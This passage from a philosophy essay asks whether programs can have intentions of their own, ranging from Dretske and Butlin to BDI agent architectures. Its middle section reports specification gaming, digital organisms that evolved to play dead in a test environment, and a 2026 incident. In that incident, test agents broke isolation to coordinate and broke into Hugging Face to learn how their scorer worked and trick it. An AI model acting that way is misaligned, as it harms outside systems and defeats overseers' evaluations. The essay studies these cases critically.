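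Dretske thought the extra ingredient was learning. A bird that pecks at pellets, for example, might find the red ones tasty. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly *because* the state goes with red pellets. For Dretske, the state is now something like a belief that there are red pellets ahead, and the pecking is an action. A thermostat also has an inner state that goes with the cold and switches on the heating, but a manufacturer made that connection. Evolution made a similar connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection has to come from learning.

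In 1993 Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had written about learning in artificial networks. Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy for machines to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category, and a procedure then used the correct label to adjust its connections and make the right answer more likely. AlexNet therefore has inner states that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" when in those states because of that correlation. This meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

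Butlin's diagnosis is that AlexNet's answers have no effect on which picture it sees next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. *Reinforcement learning* is different. The system acts, the action changes its situation, and it receives a number called a reward. One such system learned to play Atari video games at a human level, with the game score as its reward. It kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and after each move it adjusted this estimate in the direction of

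R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a routing program learns like this, with γ at 0.9. Its estimates start at zero, and each adjustment is half the amount the formula gives. From the depot it can either deliver a nearby parcel, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, or stop to collect a tunnel pass, which brings no reward itself but lets it use the tunnel for a reward of 10. The first time it uses the tunnel, the formula gives 10, and its estimate for using the tunnel rises to 5. The next time it collects the pass, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for collecting the pass rises to 2.25. The nearby parcel can never be worth more than 1, so the program now stops for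 the pass because the pass leads to the tunnel's reward.

Butlin defines an agent as something whose learning has been sensitive to consequences in this way, and he holds that all agents have goals. An agent keeps its goals even if engineers later switch off the learning. A program that learned to copy an agent's moves from labelled examples would have no goals, even if it behaved identically. Neither would a planner whose programmer had given it a complete map. A language model trained only to predict the next word would also have no goals, because its guesses in training don't affect what it sees next. Developers now commonly train language models further by reinforcement on long tasks, and those models could count as agents under his test.

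The teleological argument therefore applies differently to different programs. If programmers wrote the routing code by hand, its aims are theirs, but if the program learned its routes from thousands of rewarded deliveries, it has the kind of history the argument requires. A defender of the borrowing view could object that the engineers still chose the reward. But evolution settled what tastes good to the bird, and Dretske still counts the pecking as the bird's own action. It is hard to see why the program should lack an aim of its own just because people, rather than evolution, chose what to reward.

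A better reason for caution is that a program might own its goals in Butlin's sense without intending anything in Bratman's. Butlin says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. His Atari player could have the goal of a high score without settling on any plan, much like the routing program that recomputes everything from scratch each second.

### Something at stake

A different argument starts from the fact that the program has nothing to lose. If the parcel arrives late, a patient may suffer and the firm may lose a contract, but the server keeps running as before. A bacterium, by contrast, dies if it fails to find sugar. Some biologists and philosophers, who call their approach *organismic*, think that having something to lose is what separates things with aims from things without them.

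1. Something has aims of its own only if it matters to that thing whether it succeeds.
2. Success matters only to something that has to keep itself going by its own activity.
3. Organisms do this, since they constantly rebuild the bodies that do the rebuilding.
4. Programs don't, since other people supply their power, parts and repairs.
5. So programs have no aims of their own.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave an influential definition of agency along these lines in 2009. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be the active source of what it does, and regulate what it does by a norm. In an organism, the most basic norm is to stay alive. The biologist Johannes Jaeger has applied the approach to artificial intelligence, arguing that organisms manufacture themselves and can set their own goals, whereas an algorithm works towards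 a target that someone outside it has supplied.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Suppose the firm runs ten routing programs and deletes any that misses three deadlines. Each program's survival now depends on its deliveries, but we would hardly say that deliveries have begun to matter to it. An organismic theorist can explain this by pointing out that the firm maintains the program, which plays no part in making or repairing what it runs on. But if a robot found its own electricity and replaced its own worn parts, and did enough of this, the argument would give us no reason to say that its aims were borrowed. The argument therefore excludes today's programs because they don't maintain themselves, and leaves open whether other machines could have aims of their own.

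This view also has trouble with ordinary human intentions. People on hunger strike intend something that threatens their survival, and the driver of van 12 intends to deliver a parcel on time but will survive if it is late. Defenders can say that only creatures that keep themselves alive can care about anything, and that some of them later come to care about other things. That seems reasonable, but it makes staying alive a condition for having any aims without explaining how a particular aim comes to be one's own. Someone could then ask whether there is another way to come to have aims. Butlin sets this approach aside as too closely tied to biology to be useful for his question about machines.

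### Baker's missing "I"

In *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981), Lynne Rudder Baker based her objection on Castañeda's definition of intending, which involves endorsing the thought "I shall do A", rather than on metabolism. Berkich reconstructs her argument as follows:

1. Only something that can form intentions can act on its own account.
2. Only something with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
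3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot act on their own account.

Baker used *irreducible* to mean that no description of oneself can stand in for "I", as the Oedipus case illustrates. She thought that having a first-person perspective also involves being able to think of one's thoughts as one's own. In support of the third premise, she argued that a computer has only third-person information, which it transforms by rules, and that "no amount of third-person information about oneself ever compels a shift" to the first person. Even if dispatch unit 7 had every third-person fact about dispatch unit 7, none of those facts would identify the unit as "me".

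She concluded from this that computers could not lie, because lying requires an intention to deceive. They couldn't be malevolent, or even try to avoid mistakes. They also couldn't assert, ask or promise anything, since those are intentional acts. If she is right, the printed line "tunnel, because bridge closed" isn't a statement by the program.

Berkich attacks the second premise by pointing out that the word "I" doesn't appear in Davidson's account of acting with an intention. Baker could answer that it is implicit in the belief the account requires, since Davidson's sailor has to believe that by reefing the sail *he himself* will keep the boat upright. Berkich replies that this belief can be read in two ways. Its content might include "I", which does require self-consciousness, or it might be about someone who is in fact the sailor, which requires only that something in him represents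 him. A machine could represent itself without anyone having to explain consciousness first.

That reply is incomplete, because a belief about oneself guides action only if it is connected to one's own behaviour in the right way. Oedipus believed that the killer of Laius should leave Thebes, but he didn't prepare to leave because he didn't know that he was the killer. A program can have the right kind of connection. If unit 7 reads that unit 7's outgoing queue is full and therefore stops adding to its own queue, its record of unit 7 serves some of the function of "I". Baker and Berkich disagree about whether that is enough for intending.

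Baker later allowed for an intermediate case by distinguishing a *robust* first-person perspective, which includes a concept of oneself and which only persons have, from a *rudimentary* one, which infants and dogs also have. A dog that buried a bone can reason: want bone, bone is over there, so dig over there. "There" means there from where the dog is standing, so the dog reasons from its own position without having a concept of itself. For Baker, this is enough for a minimal kind of agency, though not for the reflective or moral kinds.

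Berkich suggests extending the rudimentary perspective to artefacts, since a rover that steers around a rock in front of it has a point of view in roughly the sense that a dog does. Baker had also come to think that being an artefact was no defect in itself, and she expected the line between artefacts and natural objects to blur. But the conclusion about machines is Berkich's, and he admits that someone who keeps Baker's early view of programming could reject even this. He argues separately that her view of programming leaves out machines that learn. He also points out that Baker never explained how a child gets from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one. Without that explanation, it is difficult to be sure that a machine could never make the same transition.

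### Johnson against Powers

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems*, argued in 2006 that computers carry intentionality without intending anything. She listed five conditions for an action:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an *intending to act*.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The mental states cause the outward behaviour.
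4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

She thinks a computer can meet the last four of these conditions if we substitute its internal states for mental ones. In her view, it fails the first because it has no mental states, and even if it had them, none would be an intention to act.

To show what this extra state is, Johnson imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something terrible and want to stop her, and both see a gun. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Johnson says John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom, and she admits this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some programs are unpredictable too, but she says we can't know whether they are unpredictable in the way that matters.

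She argues that designers *poise* artefacts to behave in certain ways, which she calls the artefact's own intentionality, so she doesn't regard artefacts as neutral. A landmine, for example, is poised to explode under a certain weight. When a child steps on it years after the war, she attributes the explosion jointly to the people who designed it, the soldiers who laid it and the mine itself. She says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns better techniques as it goes. The program "learns as it was programmed to learn", even though its designer may no longer know how it works.

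Johnson acknowledges that nobody intended to kill that child. If the mine borrowed an intention, it was the more general one of killing whoever stepped there. The idea of borrowed intention therefore works best when the person's intention was broad enough to cover what happened, and it is less convincing when a program produces an outcome its designer never had in mind, even in general terms.

Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, builds on his earlier work with Johnson but breaks with it. He still accepts that every artefact has *external* intentional states, which its makers put there. The shape of a shovel handle, for example, is in a sense about the human hand. But he thinks computers could also have *internal* ones, which would be their own reasons for acting. Suppose a computer stores the information that certain coordinates stand for Jones, that Jones is to be killed,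 and that it should now use lethal force against him. Powers is inclined to credit the computer with the killing if these states cause it in the normal running of the software, but not if a power surge flips the same switches.

Critics will object that a computer contains only voltages, not reasons. Powers answers that there are no reasons among a person's neurons either. A brain scan might show a great deal about someone's odd behaviour, but it wouldn't show the person's reasons, which belong to a different level of explanation. We know our own reasons directly but learn other people's only from what they say and do, so he asks what evidence anyone could have that a computer's states mean nothing *to the computer*.

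This shows that Johnson claims too much. If we can't know whether a machine's unpredictability resembles human freedom, we can't conclude, as she does, that computers can never be independent moral agents. But Powers also claims too much. If we have no evidence that a computer's states mean nothing to it, it doesn't follow that we have evidence they mean something, and one could ask his question about a thermostat. He also argues that intentional states don't require consciousness, since a book has contents and isn't conscious. But a book's contents are the clearest case of borrowed meaning, so the example shows that external states don't require consciousness and leaves open whether internal ones do.

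### Dennett's survival machine

Dennett thought this view rested on a mistake about ourselves. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to spend the next four hundred years asleep in a capsule. You build a large robot to carry the capsule and keep it safe and powered. You can't foresee what the robot will run into, so you design it to find energy, avoid dangers, make its own plans and do deals with other robots when that helps. Its whole purpose is to keep you alive. If a designed thing only borrows its aims from its designer, then every aim the robot ever has is really yours, however clever it becomes.

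But we are also what Richard Dawkins called "survival machines," carrying our genes as the robot carries you while you sleep. If the robot's aims are borrowed from you because you designed it to protect you, ours are borrowed from our genes. Dennett accepted this and concluded that people do have intentions, but not of a special, original kind that robots lack. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed the suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it wasn't controversial.

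The natural defence is that genes have no intentions, so people can't have borrowed theirs from genes, whereas the sleeper in the capsule really does want to reach the twenty-fifth century. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why the robot's aims should be any less its own for having come from someone who already had aims. The ambitious parents had aims too, and the aims they gave their child can still be the child's own. And if people's intentions are their own partly because they can go against the interests of their genes, as when people use contraception, then a robot that abandoned the capsule to save itself would seem to have the same claim.

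Searle can give a different answer, because his argument doesn't depend on where a thing came from. He holds that brains have certain causal powers that programs alone don't provide, whoever or whatever designed the brain. A teleological theorist can say that selection is what makes an aim original, so our aims can be our own even though we evolved. But then a robot that learned its way through four centuries may also have original aims. An organismic theorist can say that we maintain ourselves as well as our genes, and will want to know how far the robot does the same. All three answers give up the idea that a thing's aims are borrowed simply because somebody designed it. They rely instead on what the thing is made of, what happened to it or what it stands to lose.

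Dennett tried to raise the same problem for aboutness with the example of a drinks machine. The machine was built in the United States to accept quarters, and it enters a certain internal state when it detects one. If it is moved to Panama, where quarter-balboas fit the slot equally well, its new owners will be happy for it to enter that state when it detects one of those. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but what the state indicates seems to depend on who is using the machine and for what. Most philosophers accept this about drinks machines but think their own beliefs are different. Dennett held that what a belief is about also depends on its function for its owner, and that no further fact inside the head determines it.

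### A man from the swamp

Davidson supplied the hardest case for anyone who relies on history. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, goes to Davidson's house and seems to start writing philosophy.

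Swampman has never learned anything, and natural selection didn't shape him, because he has no ancestors. If aims require a history, he has no aims and isn't even trying to open the front door. Yet it certainly looks as if he intends to go home, and many people take this as a sign that the teleological account is wrong.

Defenders of this view mostly accept that Swampman, Davidson's imagined replica of himself, would at first have no intentions. Butlin, citing Millikan and Shea, thinks such a creature would not immediately be an agent, and Davidson himself denied that his replica would have any thoughts. Defenders can explain why the rest of us find it so clear that Swampman is an agent. Everything we have met that looked and behaved like a person also had a person's history, so we never had to ask whether we were judging by history or by appearance and behaviour. Butlin's word "immediately"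 matters because Swampman could begin to learn from the consequences of his actions within minutes. Still, it is uncomfortable to say that he begins to intend things at some point when his behaviour need not change at that point.

The other accounts don't have this problem. Swampman's brain has whatever causal powers Davidson's had, so Searle can say that Swampman has intentions from the first moment. The organismic theorist can say the same, since Swampman's body starts to maintain itself at once.

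A swamp program could also exist if a faulty disk happened to write out, bit for bit, the routing program that learned its way to the tunnel pass. For Searle, neither program would have intentions merely by running. On Butlin's account, the trained program would have goals and the duplicate wouldn't, although both would send van 12 down the same streets as long as learning stayed switched off. An investigator with complete access to both running systems couldn't tell which was which without the firm's training records.

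## The view that unplanned behaviour shows a program's own intentions

The routing program that learned to stop for a tunnel pass was still delivering parcels, as the firm wanted. Now suppose its engineers reward it for each parcel recorded as delivered on time, and the firm's computer records a delivery once the van comes within fifty metres of the address. After some weeks of training, the program starts sending van 12 past the hospital at ten to five without leaving the driver time to stop. When roadworks close that street, it picks another within fifty metres of the building. The dispatcher complains that the program "is just trying to get the vans near the door".

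Nobody at the firm wanted this, so it is hard to see whose aim it could be. Some people conclude that it must be the program's:

1. A program sometimes steadily pursues an outcome that no designer or user intended.
2. A program can borrow an aim only from someone who has it.
3. So in these cases the program has not borrowed its aim from its designers or users.
4. So the aim is the program's own, or it is nobody's.

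An opponent can reply that the aim is nobody's, so the outcome keeps happening without anything aiming at it. An opponent can also attack the first step by arguing that the designers did intend the outcome, but indirectly. People were making this second reply long before any program had surprised its makers.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate" anything, and that it could do whatever we know how to order it to do. If that is true of all computers, any goal a program seems to have is one that a person gave it.

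Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said machines often surprised him, and that people who think this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can write ten lines of code and have no idea what they will print. But Lovelace's defenders can accept this, because the consequences of an order can surprise the person who gave it and still be consequences of that order.

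Turing also suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. As Berkich quotes him, he acknowledged that this might seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react to anything that happens to it. He replied that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes only lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because a constitution can lay down how laws change without containing the laws. The routing program's engineers likewise wrote a fixed formula for adjusting its estimates, but the estimates themselves come from thousands of deliveries. Turing added that the teacher of such a machine will often know little about what is going on inside it.

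### Wiener against Samuel

Ten years later the dispute turned to intentions. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

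Wiener's main evidence was IBM's checkers program. Game-playing programs of the time gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and chose the move with the best total. A learning program also periodically reviewed past games to work out which weights best separated the wins from the losses. After ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers program could beat its programmer. He thought that as such methods spread, designers would lose sight of "what the real tactical intentions of many of its operations may be".

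Wiener was worried about control. A machine that learned strategy from a war game might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation. A bottle factory set to maximise production might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy. Wiener said that we may be able to understand any machine in principle, but not necessarily before it has finished what it is doing.

Arthur Samuel, who had programmed IBM's checkers machine, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "or they are subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe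 either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as the machine's. Wiener never persuaded him. In a later set of comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel praised one of Wiener's earlier papers as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. Samuel's view was common. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, told readers of *Fortune* that a machine could do nothing original until a researcher had painstakingly instructed it in how to be original.

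Samuel's idea of a subsidiary intention fits his own program well. If the program learned to keep its pieces mobile, it did so because mobile pieces help to win, and Samuel wanted it to win. But the idea doesn't fit van 12, because driving past the hospital doesn't help deliver parcels. That behaviour is subsidiary only to the rule the engineers wrote, not to anything the firm intended. When Samuel speaks of the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", he treats what programmers intend and what they specify as the same thing, but the two can differ widely, as they did in the bottle factory.

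Wiener didn't show that the machine has intentions either. The unsold bottles ruin the factory's owner whether or not the machinery was trying to make them. Samuel's choice between magic and illusion also leaves out Dennett's view that human actions are as mechanical as a robot's and that people really do have intentions.

### A chess queen and a Mars rover

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett described a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet no line of the program contained anything like "get the queen out early".

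This could come about through weighted features of the kind Wiener describes. Suppose a program counts the squares that each piece can move to. After both players have advanced the king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach four squares from its starting position and thirteen from h5. Moving a knight to its usual square, f3, only raises that knight's count from three to five. The program therefore brings out its queen, and it will do much the same in many other games, although its code treats the queen like any other piece.

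Dennett used the story to argue that we can correctly ascribe an attitude to something without finding a matching sentence stored inside it. The story is weaker evidence that the attitude is the program's own. One could test this by giving the program a position in which moving a rook opens up more squares than moving the queen. If it moves the rook, its aim was mobility rather than an early queen, and its programmer chose mobility as a way to win. Samuel could call that aim a subsidiary intention and add that the programmer chose it badly.

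Berkich argues more directly that programs get beyond what their programmers supply. He compares the picture of programming that he finds in Baker's early work to a wind-up toy car. A child fits a notched disk into the car, and the notches determine its route. He then improves the car in stages:

- An echo-locator detects obstacles, and the disk cuts new notches in itself to steer around them.
- The car has a destination and adjusts its notches according to whether it is getting closer.
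- The car starts with several disks, throws away those that leave it stuck and uses the others as templates for new ones.
- A disk produces further disks, which can include information about obstacles that the car has met.

These correspond to programs that sense, learn, evolve or write other programs. Berkich says that the last two kinds have, in a real sense, no programmer. His real-world example is again the Mars rovers, which got their information about the rocks in front of them from their own sensors and not from anyone on Earth.

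The rovers do show that a program's behaviour can depend on information nobody put into it. But only their routes were unplanned, and Samuel's account easily explains this, because a route around a rock serves the journey that mission control intended.

Yet Samuel also assumed that a subsidiary intention must belong to whoever had the main one, and that isn't true of people. A passenger tells a taxi driver where to go, and the driver decides to turn left. The turn serves the passenger's purpose, but the driver is the one who intends it, and the passenger may not notice. We are confident of this because we already know that taxi drivers have intentions, but we don't know whether rovers do. An unplanned route therefore doesn't show whether a rover has intentions, and the argument needs a case in which nobody planned the destination.

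### Breakdowns, by-products and pursuits

Much unplanned behaviour isn't directed at any goal. Samuel made an exception for malfunctions, and what counts as a malfunction depends on what people expect of the program. Turner's *Computational Intention* (2020) gives the example of a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If someone has adopted the definition of a greatest common divisor as the program's specification and it prints the wrong number, the program is at fault. But someone else might find the same program on a scrap of paper, run it a few times and guess that it computes greatest common divisors. If it then prints a different number, the guess was wrong.

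Both attitudes are possible towards van 12. The firm's specification requires parcels to reach their recipients, so by that standard the program is failing. The dispatcher who says the program is trying to get vans near the door is offering a theory of what it does, and that theory can be correct even though the program fails its specification.

One way to distinguish kinds of unplanned behaviour is to block the outcome and see whether the program finds another way to reach it. If an overheated component garbles the program's output and van 12 ends up in a riverside car park, that is a malfunction, and the program won't look for another route if someone closes the road there. If several vans' routes happen to meet outside a school and jam the street every afternoon, the jam is regular, but it is an accidental side effect. If the council closes the street, the jam disappears and the program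 does nothing to bring it back. But when roadworks close the street beside the hospital, the program finds another street within fifty metres. This is persistent pursuit of an outcome, the only kind of behaviour on this list that supports the argument's first step.

Some of the best-known examples of apparent pursuit come from older programs, far simpler than today's. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it still outscored human players. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers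 did not want. Nobody intended the circling, though people had set up the points that rewarded it. In a later experiment with the game CoinRun, a program learned to pursue the wrong thing even though its reward was correct, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many similar stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In digital evolution, programs or simulated creatures multiply with random changes, and those that do best by some measure leave the most descendants. Karl Sims, for instance, selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk. Some instead evolved tall bodies and moved quickly by falling over. This defeated Sims's purpose, but the falling creatures weren't pursuing anything.

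Another story looks much more like pursuit. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Programs then evolved that recognised the test environment and stopped copying themselves there, in effect playing dead. When Ofria made the test more like the programs' ordinary surroundings, programs evolved that copied themselves faster only some of the time, so some passed the test.

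The persistence that made the programs look determined to get past him belonged to the whole population over many generations. A program that failed the test was eliminated, so it could not try another trick. The next trick appeared through a chance mutation in some other program. Few people would say that a population has intentions. For the argument to work, the program that supposedly has the aim must also be the one that persists.

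### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

A more recent case meets that condition better. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing language agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions, on a set of computer-security tasks called ExploitGym. Some agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study what the agents had done.

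METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They based this on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

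The agents' situation makes this motive plausible. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours they had found out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, which OpenAI had not set it up to do. An agent with that belief had little use for a stolen answer and much to gain from knowing how the scorer made its decisions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists other reasons that appeared in the agents' written reasoning, including the hope of finding solutions to particular tasks, but learning about the scorer in order to trick it was the most common.

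According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had earlier reported a different motive for the same break-in, saying that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Both accounts explain why agents would want to get into Hugging Face, but wanting solutions doesn't explain why agents that could already produce correct answers kept going.

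The agents were persistent. They worked on several different ways of making a cheat look legitimate, and hundreds of them dropped other projects when the attack began to look promising. They lost interest in Hugging Face after finding nothing useful there about the scorer, although by then many of the agents' runs had also ended. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. That is hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass its own task, though many of those who took the risk thought they had already ruined their chances of passing.

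Samuel would probably have said that OpenAI told the agents to pass the tasks and that everything else followed. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* at the forum LessWrong similarly described the agents as working backwards from the dull goal of passing the task. OpenAI also wanted agents that don't give up easily. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says in a heading that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. But OpenAI wanted to find out whether the agents could do the tasks, and tricking the scorer would have defeated that purpose. Like the vans driving past the hospital, the agents pursued what served the measure rather than the people who had set it. Many of the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

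The evidence about the motives of the agents in the incident has limits. METR could not run its own tests on the internal OpenAI model behind most of the activity. There was far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and warned that these were often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis even though it had taken part in the incident, though Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at only about five per cent. The written reasoning of the agents being studied may also not reveal everything that influenced their behaviour. OpenAI's terms excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, which matters most to anyone who thinks that aims depend on a history of learning.

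### What a river lacks

Even if the agents steadily worked toward an outcome that no person had intended, the agents might not intend it either. A river reaches the sea without anyone intending it to. It flows around boulders, and if a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over the top. Yet the river doesn't intend to reach the sea, so steadily reaching an unplanned outcome despite obstacles isn't enough for having an intention.

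But the river gets past its obstacles differently from the rover. Gravity and pressure push the water at each point, and the sea's location doesn't affect which way the water turns in the hills. It won't climb a ridge to reach lower ground on the other side, even if someone digs a deep basin there. A rover can drive away from its destination to get around a crater, and the learning program stops for a tunnel pass that brings no reward by itself. They take these steps because of where the steps lead, so the rover changes course if mission control changes its destination.

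Wiener did much to explain this difference. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits him with accounting for purposes and goals in terms of feedback and control. A system with feedback measures how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the gap, while a river has no target and measures nothing. But a thermostat has feedback as well, and someone who doubts that thermostats intend anything will ask for more. To get from unplanned behaviour to an intention, a supporter of the argument has to add at least three things:

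- **Dependence on the outcome.** The program takes a step because of what the step leads to, and drops it when it no longer helps.
- **Something inside that stands for the outcome.** This guides the program's behaviour and can be mistaken. The agents acted on a false belief about the scorer, but a river can't be wrong about where the sea is.
- **Being set on the outcome.** The program treats the outcome as settled and plans around it, as Bratman's account requires.

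The program steering the boat in the lagoon probably meets the first of these conditions, because it learned to turn in circles by earning points for doing so. It is much less clear that the program was set on anything. The Hugging Face agents more plausibly meet all three conditions, since they wrote about the scorer, divided up the work of learning about it and gave up approaches that failed. Someone who agrees with Searle or Baker will still deny that the agents intended anything, because neither thinks that working in the right way is enough for intention.

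If a program met the conditions for intending an outcome, it would hardly matter whether anyone had planned that outcome. The program that takes van 12 through the tunnel might meet them even though the dispatcher typed in its deadline. Unplanned behaviour is useful mainly as evidence, because it rules out the possibility that we are mistaking a designer's aim for the program's.

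## Intention as a working part of a program

Since the 1980s, programmers have been building software that settles on an outcome and plans around it. Bratman helped start this work in 1988, when he, David Israel and Martha Pollack published a design for an artificial agent based on his theory of human planning. Computer scientists now call designs of this kind the *belief-desire-intention architecture*, or BDI. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the outcomes it has some reason to bring about, and its intentions are the outcomes it has settled on, along with its plans for reaching them. Agiollo and Omicini explain in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) that an agent's desires can conflict, but its intentions have to be consistent.

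### Too little time to think again

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains why software might need intentions as well as beliefs and desires. A program that has data on the state of the roads and the value of each delivery could simply take the best available action at every moment. According to the paper, this goes wrong when the world changes about as fast as the program can choose an action.

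Suppose the delivery firm has grown so much that working out the best schedule for all its vans takes forty seconds, while a new traffic report arrives every ten seconds. A program that followed classical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing the best option given probabilities and payoffs, would start again after every report and never finish. An ordinary computer program would carry out the morning's schedule to the end, even if that sent van 12 to a closed bridge. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the current choice and reconsider it only when something important changes. They call the stored choice the system's intentions.

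This argument assumes that thinking takes time. If the program could work out a new schedule instantly, it could do so after every report, and this reason for storing a choice would disappear. Bratman's explanation of why people make plans depends on the same assumption.

Rao and Georgeff's main example is OASIS, a system for managing arrivals at Sydney airport, which was being tested on live radar data when they wrote. Up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once. Each arriving aircraft had its own agent, and other agents modelled the wind or worked out the landing order. The sequencing agent kept to its chosen order until it believed that every aircraft had landed in that order or that the next one could no longer make its assigned time. If the wind changed but all the aircraft could still land on schedule, the agent didn't reconsider the order.

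### One turn of the loop

A BDI program repeats a short cycle over and over. At ten past four, van 12 is driving towards the bridge with the hospital parcel when two messages arrive. One reports that a tree has closed the bridge, and the other asks for a van to collect a package from the airport at half past four. A BDI version of the routing program could deal with them like this:

1. It updates its beliefs, replacing "the bridge is open" with "the bridge is closed".
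2. It generates options by searching a library of plans that programmers wrote in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a condition that must hold before the program can use it, and a list of steps. The closure triggers the plans for crossing by tunnel and by ferry, and the request triggers the plan for airport collections.
3. It filters the options against its current intentions. The airport collection would make van 12 miss its five o'clock deadline, so the program discards it without checking how much the customer would pay.
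4. It picks a plan. The tunnel would get the van to the hospital at 4.35 and the ferry at 4.50, so it picks the tunnel.
5. It acts, which here means sending the driver a single instruction to turn left.
6. It decides whether to reconsider. The parcel hasn't arrived but still can by five, so the program keeps the delivery and starts the cycle again.

In Rao and Georgeff's working systems, the intention is stored in a *run-time stack*, a list of unfinished tasks with the newest on top. Van 12's stack, from bottom to top, is getting the parcel to the hospital by five, crossing the river, taking the tunnel, and turning left. When the bridge closed, the program removed the bridge plan from the stack and left everything underneath it in place. The stack therefore fills Bratman's three roles, at least in outline, since the lower tasks set the problem for the tasks above them and rule out the airport.

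The program chooses among plans but doesn't invent them. Agiollo and Omicini note that this is true of most BDI systems. Someone who agrees with Samuel will therefore say that all the program's intentions are subsidiary to those of the people who wrote the plan library. The design seems to make programs easier to change. Rao and Georgeff report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air combat simulation cut the time needed to alter the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. They give some of the credit to a language that lets users write in terms of mental attitudes. But splitting a program into separate plans would probably have helped a good deal whatever the plans were called.

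### Choice with commitment

The working systems came with attempts to state in logic what an intention is. The best known is by Cohen and Levesque, who build intentions out of beliefs and goals. They begin by defining a *persistent goal*:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

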